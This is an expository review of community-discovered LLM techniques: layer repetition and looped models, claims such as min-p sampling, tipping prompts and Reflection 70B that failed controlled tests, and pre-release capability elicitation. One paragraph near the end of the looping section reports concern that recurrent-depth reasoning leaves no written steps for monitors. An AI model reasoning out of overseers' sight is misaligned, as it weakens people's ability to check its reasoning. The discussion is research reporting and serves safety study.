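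There was little reason to expect this to work, because during training a layer only receives the output of the layer just before it, while in Goliath some layers received the output of one that normally comes several places later. The model still wrote coherent text, though it was not a large improvement in quality. David Noel Ng, the hobbyist who later topped the leaderboard, wrote that the astounding thing was "that the damn thing functioned at all". It worked partly because a transformer layer adds an update to the internal state instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers take in and produce much the same kind of numbers.

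The next month Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, described a model that repeated the layers of just one parent. They worked for Upstage, a South Korean company, and started from Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They copied it, removed the last 8 layers from the original and the first 8 from the copy, and joined the two:

2 × (32 − 8) = 48 layers

A token goes through layers 1 to 24, returns to layer 9 and continues to layer 32, so the middle 16 layers run twice. Stacking two complete copies would have sent the output of layer 32 into layer 1, and the team thought that jump was too large for further training to repair quickly.

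The 48-layer model at first did worse than Mistral 7B. After more training it averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Some of that gain may have come from the training and not the extra layers. Training also lets the two copies of each repeated layer become different, so they are no longer true repeats. Kim and colleagues noted that a hobbyist model, Undi95's Mistral-11B, had extended Mistral in the same way at about the same time. Amateurs and professionals thus seem to have discovered stacking in parallel, but only the company could afford the training that made it worthwhile.

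### Ng's search, mid-2024

Ng had spent about five years in neurobiology research before taking up language models as a hobby. He had noticed that chatbots could hold a conversation in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits people cannot read at sight. He guessed that a model's early layers translate any input into an internal language, its middle layers do the reasoning, and its late layers translate back. Goliath led him to suspect that the middle layers would tolerate rearrangement. If he was right, repeating some of them would give a model more capacity for reasoning, while repeating the early or late layers would not help.

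He tested the idea on Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 80 layers. Quantization let him run it on two gaming graphics cards. He tried every block of consecutive layers, from single layers to the entire stack. There are 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such blocks, which makes 3,241 configurations including the unaltered model.

Running a full set of benchmarks on each would have taken too long, so Ng used two short probes. In the first, the model had to solve a very hard arithmetic problem, such as finding the cube root of a huge number, without writing out any steps. Models often got these almost right, leaving off the last digit or swapping two, so marking answers only right or wrong would have missed how close they came. The second tested emotional intelligence by having the model rate how strongly characters in a scene felt various emotions. The two tasks have little in common, so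 a block that improved both was more likely to help in general.

Ng drew the results as heat maps, with the start of the block on one axis and its end on the other. The best blocks for arithmetic and for emotions were not the same, and he chose a compromise, layers 45 to 51. Counting from 0, the altered model runs its layers in this order:

0, 1, …, 51, 45, 46, …, 79

That is 87 steps instead of 80, or about 9 percent more computation per token.

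The altered model took first place on the leaderboard, which by then used a newer set of six benchmarks. Repeating the layers raised its average score by 2.61 percent. Its score on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, rose by 17.72 percent, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell by 2.05 percent. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

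The leaderboard's known weaknesses matter less here than they did for merges, because Ng had picked the block with his own probes. Choosing the best of 3,240 blocks must have inflated that block's probe scores, but not its scores on questions he hadn't used to choose it. This is still a single result for one model, and the smaller changes could be noise.

Ng released the model in 2024 but did not explain how he had made it until March 2026. He had hoped to write an academic paper, then gave up and started a blog. The users von Hippel describes share early partly to gain recognition, but Ng's wish for recognition led him to keep his method private.

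### Small samples in the replications

Other hobbyists tried the method soon after reading about it. One repeated three layers of Devstral, a programming model with 24 billion weights, and reported that its score on a logic test rose from 22 to 76 percent. The test had only 50 questions, but a jump that large is unlikely to be luck. However, the original score was close to the 20 percent expected from guessing, since each question had five options. A capable model that scores this low may be giving answers that the scoring program cannot read, and the extra layers may have changed how it wrote them.

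*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026), an independent researcher's paper that builds on Ng's post, reports a similar jump. Repeating three early layers of Mistral 7B raised its score on a reasoning probe from 29.4 to 70.6 percent, or from 5 to 12 right answers out of 17. On a broader set of 250 questions, its score fell from 52.8 to 47.2 percent.

The uncertainty in such scores is easy to estimate. If a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n of them has a standard error of

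√( p × (1 − p) / n )

If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score is about 12 percentage points with 17 questions, 7 with 50 and 3 with 250. The Mistral block was also the best of 12 that Panuganti tried, which makes a lucky score more likely.

Panuganti concludes that repeating layers helps models with up to 3 billion weights and harms those with 7 billion or more, but the evidence is thin. One small Qwen model improved from 60.0 to 60.4 percent, a difference of a single question. Only TinyLlama, the smallest Llama-style model, improved by clearly more than chance would explain, from 16.4 to 26.4 percent.

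### What researchers had published by then

By March 2026, several research teams had described related methods. In July 2025, *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* looked for a separate route through a trained model's layers for each question. A search program tried skipping or repeating up to four layers at a time and put more computation into changes that had already worked. In October, *Dr.LLM* used the results of such searches to train routers, small add-on networks that determine whether the model skips each layer, runs it once or repeats it.

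In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated only the attention part of each layer. They found that repeating it one or two extra times in the first few layers often improved performance considerably, even without further training. Under Ng's theory, the first layers handle translation, so there is no reason to expect this improvement.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues came closest to repeating Ng's search, apparently without knowing of it, in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026). They tested every possible block of layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, running each block three times and scoring the result on a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns. Every version scored below the ordinary model's 68.75 percent, and some did little better than guessing. This does not contradict Ng's result, because he used two passes and a model more than 30 times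 as large, but it shows that the method doesn't work everywhere.

They then averaged the internal states from the different passes, which kept the result closer to normal. Repeating the best block, layers 10 to 13, now gave a score of 69.53 percent. That gain of 0.78 points is smaller than the standard error of 1.3, and they had chosen the block using the same benchmark. On school math problems, which they had not used to choose the block, the score rose from 25.0 to 26.0. Most of their other gains were even smaller, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model got worse about as often as it got better.

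Ng was therefore the first person known to have improved a large finished model by repeating its layers, but not the first to publish a method of that kind.

### A layer as one step of a calculation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, proposed a reason why plain repetition fails and a gentler alternative. A layer, or a block of layers, takes in a state x and returns x plus an update F(x). This is the same operation as a step of Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate how a quantity changes continuously. If F(x) is the speed at which x changes, one pass through the block estimates the value of x after one unit of time.

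Suppose x starts at 1 and F(x) = −0.5x. One pass gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating the block subtracts half of what is left and gives 0.25, which is an estimate for two units of time, not one. Chen and colleagues instead take two steps of half the size. The first gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the second gives 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625. The exact value after one unit of time is e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, so the half-steps come closer to it than the ordinary pass. With K smaller steps, the rule is

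new state = (1 − 1/K) × old state + (1/K) × output of the block

Their main version then averages the result with the output of one ordinary pass.

They tested it on seven families of models, usually on four layers near the middle. Plain repetition lowered scores almost everywhere. In one test, six plain passes cut the average on 16 tasks from 55.6 to 37.9 percent. The damped version raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 57.1 to 59.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 hardly changed and 6 got worse.

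The largest of these gains may be somewhat inflated, because the paper reports the best configuration for each family of models. Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test, fixing the settings before they scored a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. The model's scores rose on all eight accuracy benchmarks, but only by 0.19 to 1.14 points.

The comparison of plain and damped repetition supports the part of the theory that says overshooting does harm, which is clear. It is much less clear that a more accurate calculation helps, because the later layers never learned to work with the exact value. In the example, they were trained to work with 0.5. Half-steps might work better than plain repetition simply because they make smaller changes.

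The midpoint method, which is more accurate, can help tell these possibilities apart. It also runs the block twice, but uses the first run only to estimate the speed halfway through. In the example, the state halfway is 0.75, the speed there is −0.375, and the result is 0.625.

| Method | Result | Distance from exact value (0.607) | Distance from ordinary output (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0 |
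| Plain repetition | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.25 |
| Two half-steps | 0.5625 | 0.044 | 0.0625 |
| Midpoint method | 0.625 | 0.018 | 0.125 |

Chen and colleagues tried the midpoint method and other refined methods, but none was reliably better than the simpler half-steps. If the gains came from accuracy, the midpoint method should usually have done better. The researchers also trained a tiny network to illustrate the theory. Its error was 0.015 without repetition, 0.36 with two half-steps and 2.88 with plain repetition, so the half-steps avoided most of the damage but were still worse than running the network normally.

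### Better reasoning or better formatting?

*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper with nearly the same title, reported far larger gains. Qwen3-8B normally solved 42.3 percent of the easiest of five sets of math problems. A search that could skip and repeat layers separately for each problem found a sequence of layers that gave the right answer for 92.4 percent.

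However, the search checked each route against the answer key and counted a problem as solved if any route gave the right answer. Allowing many attempts raises the score by itself. The figure shows that many problems have a route that works, but not how to pick it without knowing the answer. Li and colleagues therefore trained a router to choose a route from the question alone, and reported that this also improved accuracy.

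Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, which was prompted by Ng's post and began with a version of his experiment. They repeated and deleted every block of Qwen3-8B in turn and measured the effect on part of MMLU-Pro. Repeating layers 18 to 22 without damping improved the score. Blocks that combined layers from before and after layer 6 ruined the score.

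Westerhoff and colleagues then repeated the searches on six models and confirmed most of Li and colleagues' findings about them. But under the original conditions, the router helped only where the prompt led the model to answer in the wrong format or reach the 50-token limit before answering. Some changes to the layers happened to correct these problems, and one fixed change applied to every question corrected them better than the router did. When they used a prompt that already produced the right format, the router ranked running the layers normally first for every question.

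The token limit also explains why a fixed change raised Qwen3-32B's score from 51.6 to 62.0 percent on the second-easiest set of problems. The change made the model answer sooner, before it reached the limit, but did not improve its reasoning.

They also compared taking one answer from each of five fixed changes to the layers with sampling five answers from the unaltered model. The changes produced at least one right answer for 43 percent of the problems on average, compared with 37 percent for sampling. Varying the layers therefore gave a more useful variety of answers than random sampling, although someone would still have to pick out the right one.

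### Weighing the explanations

Ng came to think that training forms "circuits" in the middle of a model, each a block of layers that performs a complete operation and is useful to repeat only as a whole. Some evidence fits the broader idea that models have early, middle and late stages. In Qwen3-8B, the layers' predictions change character around layers 6 and 25, and the effects of repeating or deleting a block change around the same layers. In four of the studies, including Ng's, the best blocks to repeat lie between about 40 and 65 percent of the way through the model.

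The evidence for self-contained circuits is weaker. Eyal and colleagues got their gains from the first layers, and Panuganti places the useful blocks in the first quarter and the last 15 percent of the stack. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the 25 most successful changes to Qwen3-8B on one set of problems affected many different blocks. In five of their six models, no single change solved clearly more problems than the ordinary order of layers. Different changes helped with different questions, which is evidence against a single block doing the reasoning.

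Another explanation is that the middle layers gradually refine an answer, so a second pass refines it a little more. Lys and colleagues tested this by replacing the effect of the extra pass with random noise of the same size. The noise usually did worse than the averaged passes, so what the extra pass computes seems to matter, but the differences were too small to settle the question.

One critic suggested online that repeating layers can only damage a model, and that it helps when it happens to damage something that was hurting performance. If so, deleting the same layers should also help. On Qwen3-8B, deleting late layers was roughly neutral and deleting layers elsewhere was harmful, which is evidence against this idea for that model.

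A simpler possibility is that repetition shifts the model's output slightly, which changes some close decisions. Westerhoff and colleagues found that a change of layers corrected a wrong answer about 1.5 times as often when the answer was already close to the right one. When a successful change had more than one part, undoing a single part broke the correction about half the time. Small shifts would produce very large gains when a search can check the answer key and small gains otherwise, which matches the pattern in the studies.

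Random nudges alone would not explain a consistent gain on new questions, such as Ng's gain on MuSR. But a nudge could raise a multiple-choice score by correcting a bias, such as a tendency to favour certain answer letters. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the changes their search selected on MMLU-Pro depended more on the position of the right answer than on its content. Nobody seems to have checked Ng's model for this.

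By the test used for the earlier cases, layer repetition has not yet been explained. Several accounts fit part of the evidence, but none has correctly predicted, across the models tested, repeating which block will help a given model and by how much.

### Whether the extra computation pays

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, asked whether repetition is worth its cost. If a model has N layers and repeats m of them, each token needs

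(N + m) / N

times as much computation. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft, compared each looped model with an identically trained twin that ran its layers once. They also checked whether the twin could make better use of the extra computation, for example by writing longer answers.

Without further training, running 9 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers twice raised its score on the GSM8K math problems from 89.4 to 91.4 percent. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. On harder problems the score rose from 76.0 to 76.6, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 80.2 on the harder problems and took only about a third longer than Qwen3-8B with the repeated layers.

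They also fine-tuned three sizes of a newer Qwen model with the loop in place. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, benefited, rising from 44.2 to 48.3 percent. Part of the improvement came from finishing answers that would otherwise have hit the token limit. The ordinary version rose to 54 percent with a simple rule that stopped the reasoning shortly before the limit and made the model answer. When both versions used the rule, the looped one kept a smaller lead of 57.3 to 54.8 percent for the same computation.

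The models with 4 and 9 billion weights gained nothing. The tests were hard enough to show an improvement, since the 9-billion-weight model scored 7.9 points higher on average than the smaller one. These results agree with Panuganti's finding that small models benefit most, but they don't explain Ng's success with a 72-billion-weight model. He may have succeeded because he searched for the best block, or because very large models behave differently. No published test has run the same comparisons on a model of that size.

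Laboratories had less reason than hobbyists to repeat a model's layers, because a laboratory that wants a deeper model can train one. Von Hippel's account would otherwise predict that laboratories led here, since everyone wants higher reasoning scores. Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that adding a loop makes sense only for people who cannot use a larger model because of limited memory or a small training budget. A hobbyist with two gaming cards fits that description.

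### Models that learn to loop

Repeating layers works much better when a model has been trained that way, a design researchers call recurrent depth. The idea predates the hobbyists' experiments. Universal Transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly, date from 2018. More recent examples include Huginn, trained on 800 billion tokens, and Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, Ouro's models, with up to 2.6 billion weights, compete with ordinary models several times their size.

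*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) connected looping with the kind of copying that Kim and colleagues had used. The team trained some models with loops and "grew" others, starting with a shallow network and duplicating its middle layers during training. The two kinds worked similarly inside, both relying more on their late layers than an ordinary model does. A grown model with 1.7 billion weights scored 48.0 percent on simple reasoning exercises, compared with 34.6 percent for an ordinary model of the same size. These exercises included following a value through a chain of assignments (a = 3, c = a, what is c?). Running a middle block of a grown model again after training up to doubled its accuracy on some of the exercises, even though it had not been trained with loops. How well a finished model works with repeated layers may therefore depend partly on how its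 developer built it.

OpenAI's Astra model reportedly also uses recurrent depth. No available source connects this with Goliath or Ng, and research on looped models seems a more likely origin. The reported use is limited, but Slashdot quotes several safety researchers who found it worrying. Extra passes through the layers, unlike written reasoning steps, leave no text for people or monitoring programs to read. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he was "extremely concerned" because OpenAI could later increase the recurrence until the written steps revealed little. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that models would end up doing nearly all their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor written reasoning was a core goal of the company's research.

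## Community techniques that failed controlled tests, 2024–2025

People remember step-by-step prompting because it worked. Forum users tried many other tricks in the same years, but nobody kept a list of the ones that did nothing. Three claims that failed controlled tests in 2024 and 2025 fill part of that gap: that a sampling rule called min-p improves a model's writing, that chatbots answer better when users offer them money or threaten them, and that a fine-tuned model called Reflection 70B beat its best-known rivals.

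### How chance produces success stories

Suppose a trick has no effect at all, and a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question in a test correctly. A thousand people each ask it 50 questions with the trick and 50 without. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of

√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 ) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. About 28 of the thousand people will see the score rise by 20 points or more, and about two will see it rise by at least 30. Just as many will see it fall by those amounts, but they have less reason to post about it. Someone reading the forum may then find 28 independent reports of a large gain and no failures. If those 28 people repeated the test, probably only one of them would see such a gain again.

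A person working alone can also produce a false success. Someone who tries 20 useless tricks, with a new baseline each time, has a 44 percent chance of finding at least one that seems to add 20 points. In the blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) describes a Stanford PhD student who spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to believe that researchers could make any method win by choosing which results to present.

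Detecting a small real difference takes far more data than a hobbyist usually collects. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, estimated that detecting a one-point difference between two sampling rules takes 8 to 32 answers per question on three standard benchmarks. For GSM8K, that means more than 10,000 answers for each rule.

### Min-p sampling

A chatbot chooses each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it chooses unlikely ones. At temperature T, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more common, which can make a story less predictable, but raising the temperature too far produces nonsense.

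To prevent that, many programs discard the least likely tokens first. A common rule, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90 percent. Min-p instead keeps every token whose probability reaches

cutoff = base × probability of the most likely token

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model completing a sentence that says a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent and "sunlight" 1.3 percent. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4 percent and "sunlight" rises to 8.1 percent, with less suitable words sharing the rest. Top-p keeps many of those words, which leaves "light" with a probability of only 38.2 percent. Min-p with a base of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 3.44 percent, which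 keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and raises the probability of "light" to 80.9 percent.

Andrew Baker came up with min-p and shared it with hobbyists, who spread it quickly. Researchers had already used the same kind of cutoff as part of a more complicated method. The min-p paper, which lists no institutional affiliation for Baker, appeared in July 2024. It earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, where it had the 18th-highest review score.

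The evidence for min-p came from benchmarks, a language model acting as judge, human ratings and the method's popularity. On GSM8K at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4 percent of the problems with min-p and 0.7 percent with top-p. At temperature 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, with 36.1 percent to min-p's 35.2. But the model solved 39.4 percent with no randomness, so min-p's large advantage appeared only at a temperature poorly suited to mathematics. In the human study, 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity, and the paper concluded that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p.

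*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the ratings from the original min-p paper, which were available online. The original paper had left out a third of the scores, which participants had given to plain sampling with no cutoff. It had also pooled all the settings into one statistical test. In half of those settings, top-p kept only the top 10 percent of the probability, which left it few words to choose from and lowered its scores.

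Schaeffer and colleagues excluded those settings and made 12 comparisons, covering two ratings, three temperatures and two rival methods. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual threshold, a p-value below 0.05. Because running many tests produces some false positives, the team then divided that threshold by 12, and only one comparison passed. This correction is strict, however, and at the original threshold chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average. The ratings therefore suggest some advantage for min-p, but not a consistent one.

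The min-p paper's judging test also used about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling, which gave min-p more chances at a lucky score. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a raw and a chat version, at 31 temperatures and with six settings for each cutoff rule. This took about 6,000 hours on data-centre graphics cards. When they compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings, min-p matched the other methods or did worse. In a second run with a different prompt format, it scored higher than the other methods on two models.

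The original paper's appendix contains an example of the same selection effect. A language model judged nearly 40 settings on creative writing, and the best, a min-p setting, won 56.5 percent of its comparisons with a fixed baseline. A second run of that setting with a different random seed, also listed, won 52.9 percent.

The popularity figures were also wrong. The paper reported that over 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p, but that figure was a count of search results for the name, many of them unrelated to the method. Three of the four reviewers had praised the method's adoption.

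Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the figure, added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, but they kept their conclusion. They argued that the first study had understated min-p's advantage because the software applied temperature after the cutoff. In the rainbow example, top-p would first have discarded everything except "light", so the temperature would have had no effect. They also found that readers had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a plainly incoherent story.

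The second study applied temperature first and told readers to penalise incoherence. The table shows its quality ratings, out of 10, for one set of settings.

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p (90 percent) | Min-p (base 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

Both sides cite this study. Nguyen and colleagues point out that min-p kept stories readable at temperature 3, when the other methods failed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has to use that temperature, and that min-p itself did better at lower ones.

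A higher temperature might still add enough variety to justify the loss of quality. The best evidence for this is the diversity rating of 7.80 for min-p at temperature 2 with a base of 0.05, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues believe, based on the posted data, that this rating should be 5.80.

Later tests support part of each side's case. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compared cutoff rules on ten open-weight models. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, both within the typical default range of 0.6 to 1, none of the rules reliably improved accuracy in the six models that stayed accurate as the temperature rose. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with 50 questions per benchmark, La Rosa could not rule out gains of up to 9 points. Every rule, including top-p, helped the models whose output degraded badly at 1.3.

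Results on long texts were similar. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that min-p and top-p performed about equally in two conditions. In a third, where plain sampling had collapsed, min-p won 399 comparisons and lost 100. Min-p is therefore useful at high temperatures, but the evidence does not support the claim that it is generally better.

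### Tips and threats

Many users believe that a chatbot gives better answers if the prompt promises it a tip or threatens it. This could work because models learn from human writing, and people may write more careful answers when something is at stake. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

In August 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the belief that tips and threats improve a model's answers. Their report, *I'll Pay You or I'll Kill You, But Will You Care?*, covered five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They reused the 198 science questions from their earlier report on the declining value of step-by-step prompts, added 100 engineering questions, and again asked each one 25 times with every prompt. Tips and threats generally had no significant effect on a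 model's overall score.

The same prompts did raise accuracy on some individual questions and lower it on others, and nobody could predict which. This helps explain why the belief lasts. A user who adds a threat to one failed question and gets a better answer has seen a real improvement, but the same threat may lower accuracy on the next question. Rahimi's complaint also gives reason to expect the belief to last.

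The Wharton tests used exam questions with known answers, so they do not show whether a promised tip makes a model write a longer essay or a more complete program.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested, according to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. Shumer was not an amateur as defined here, but anyone could download the model, and hobbyists were among those who tested it.

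Reflection 70B was a fine-tuned version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model drafted an answer, checked it for mistakes and then wrote a corrected version (The Decoder, 2024). Shumer credited much of its success to synthetic training data from Glaive, a company he had invested in. His team said it had used a public tool to check for overlap with the test questions.

Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection* reports that the claimed results included more than 99 percent on GSM8K. That score alone was a reason for caution. Some of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous or have wrong official answers, so even a model that solved every problem properly would lose marks.

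Outsiders ran their own tests and could not reproduce the scores. Five days after the announcement, Shumer apologised and wrote, "I got ahead of myself". Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, also admitted that the scores had not been reproducible, according to *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* in Tom's Guide.

Establishing what had gone wrong was harder, partly because some people tested the downloadable files and others tested a version running on a private server. In gileneo's *🚩 Report*, a discussion on the model's download page, some users alleged that the server was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others disputed the evidence and pointed out that anyone could run the published model.

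About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published an investigation and said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* describes two objections. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, noted that at least four scores had changed. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had enough time to train a new model. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer conceded the model had not achieved the scores first reported.

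The failure discredited the announced scores but not the idea of a model checking its own work. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in the same month.

### Do communities correct themselves faster than journals?

Reflection 70B is the best evidence that communities correct themselves quickly. Users had the weights and a list of specific scores to check, and they got an apology in less than a week. Contributors to llama.cpp had also corrected one another's figures in public.

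Forums did much worse with the other two claims, about min-p and tipping. Hobbyists had adopted min-p before the paper on it came out, and the independent tests that Nguyen and colleagues cite mostly supported it. Academics found the ratings that the paper had omitted. Nguyen and colleagues added them in March 2025, eight months after the paper first appeared, and the full critique followed in June. The belief that offering a model a tip improves its answers had circulated since at least 2023, more than a year before the Wharton test.

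Conferences were also slow to recognize the problems with min-p. ICLR's reviewers missed them, and ICLR let the presentation stand after the authors withdrew the popularity figures. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, says that conferences rejected the critique several times and that one referred it for an ethics review. A prize-winning paper at NeurIPS 2025 tried to make models' answers more varied with min-p. When that failed, the paper concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety.

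This is one side's account, and the reviewers may have had better reasons than it suggests. But researchers from several institutions share Schaeffer's general complaint. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting published errors, and propose a separate track for refutations.

How easily people could check a claim seems to have mattered more than who checked it. One careful run could show that Reflection 70B missed its announced scores, but Schaeffer and colleagues had to tune every competing sampler equally to test min-p fairly. A user who tries a tip on a few questions will often see results that seem to confirm it.

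No published study appears to have estimated what share of community techniques work in controlled tests. An estimate would require a list of techniques chosen before anyone knew which ones worked, and forums do not keep such lists.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, 2024) is the closest substitute for a controlled test of community techniques, though the five prompting techniques it tested came largely from research papers. These included emotional appeals, telling the model to act as an expert, having it read the question twice, and chain-of-thought prompting. Almost none made a statistically significant difference on the six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. But chain-of-thought prompting had produced large gains in earlier models, so a technique that fails on a newer model may have worked when people first recommended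 it.

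## What evaluators can anticipate before release, 2023–2026

Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as by attacking computer systems or making a biological weapon. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If users later get far better work out of the same model with a technique nobody had tried, those tests underestimated the risk.

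Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the effort to get a model to show the best performance it is capable of. The elicitation gap is the part they miss:

elicitation gap = best score users later obtain − best score evaluators obtained

Nobody knows at release how much of a model's ability testing has missed. Evaluators can estimate it from what happened with earlier models, or they can deliberately hide an ability in a model and see whether another team recovers it.

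### The argument from late discoveries

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) argued that no known test could rule out surprises like step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, an important ability that users found before the developers knew about it. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, wrote that developers can forecast quite accurately how well a larger model will predict text. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 using small models that together took about 0.1 percent of the final model's resources. But a laboratory that pays for a larger model cannot tell from this forecast which skills the model will have.

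Testing the finished model only partly solves the problem. Bowman, like Gwern in 2020, warned that a model may have an ability even if it fails a test of it. Bowman also warned that one success, especially a hand-picked one, does not show that a model can do something reliably, because it may have memorised that example.

Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the chain-of-thought paper came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release. Bowman dates the discovery to several months after GPT-3 became widely available. Both date it by the academic papers, but AI Dungeon's players found the technique about two months after OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI missed the ability in its own tests, but someone reading the right forum could have learned of it before the general release.

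Evaluators find some of the abilities they look for. Bowman mentions that GPT-4 could at first teach untrained people to prepare biological weapons, and that OpenAI tried hard to remove this ability. The argument from late discoveries is therefore about abilities that evaluators didn't think to test or tested with the wrong prompt. How much it matters depends on how large the gap usually is between what evaluators find before release and what people find later.

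### What later improvements are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many kinds of improvement by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and a technique then raises its score. If a model of the same family would have needed C′ to reach that score without the technique, then

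compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In the simplest cases, a small model that uses a technique beats a larger one that doesn't. On school math problems, for example, a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion weights did better than the 175-billion-weight model when a second model rated 100 of its attempts at each problem and submitted the best. The larger model had taken 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training computation.

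Other cases require more guesswork. Training the rating model to check every step of a solution, and not only the final answer, raised a math score by about 8 percentage points. A model trained with about 200 times as much computation had scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the improvement was worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times as much training. The table gives some of the other estimates.

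| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark | none | 5–50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | unchanged |
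| An agent program that explores many solutions | over 10 in programming | none | 80 times higher |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training, so far more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one. A government that watched only for very large training runs would not notice the people improving existing models.

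These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that suited their methods. The estimate for step-by-step prompting is too high because the largest model in the comparison was trained too little for its size. Data from another family of models gave much lower figures. For one math benchmark, the calculation produced a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. A huge gain may also mean only that extra training does little for that task.

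The estimates also do not measure what amateurs add. Research teams developed and tested most of the techniques, and a careful evaluator would use the best ones known from the start. The elicitation gap is the improvement that comes after that.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this remaining part. It ran GPT-4 as an agent, using a program that let the model issue commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. The 195 tasks included repairing faulty servers, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions. Before OpenAI's fine-tuning, the model succeeded 5 percent of the time. The June 2023 version succeeded 30 percent of the time with a similar agent program. METR then spent considerable effort on better tools, different prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step, which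 raised the rate to 38 percent.

The last gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training had made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it did not choose its tasks to represent dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement.

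Evaluators can also easily lower a model's performance by accident. With GPT-4, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so an evaluator who picked either would have underrated the model.

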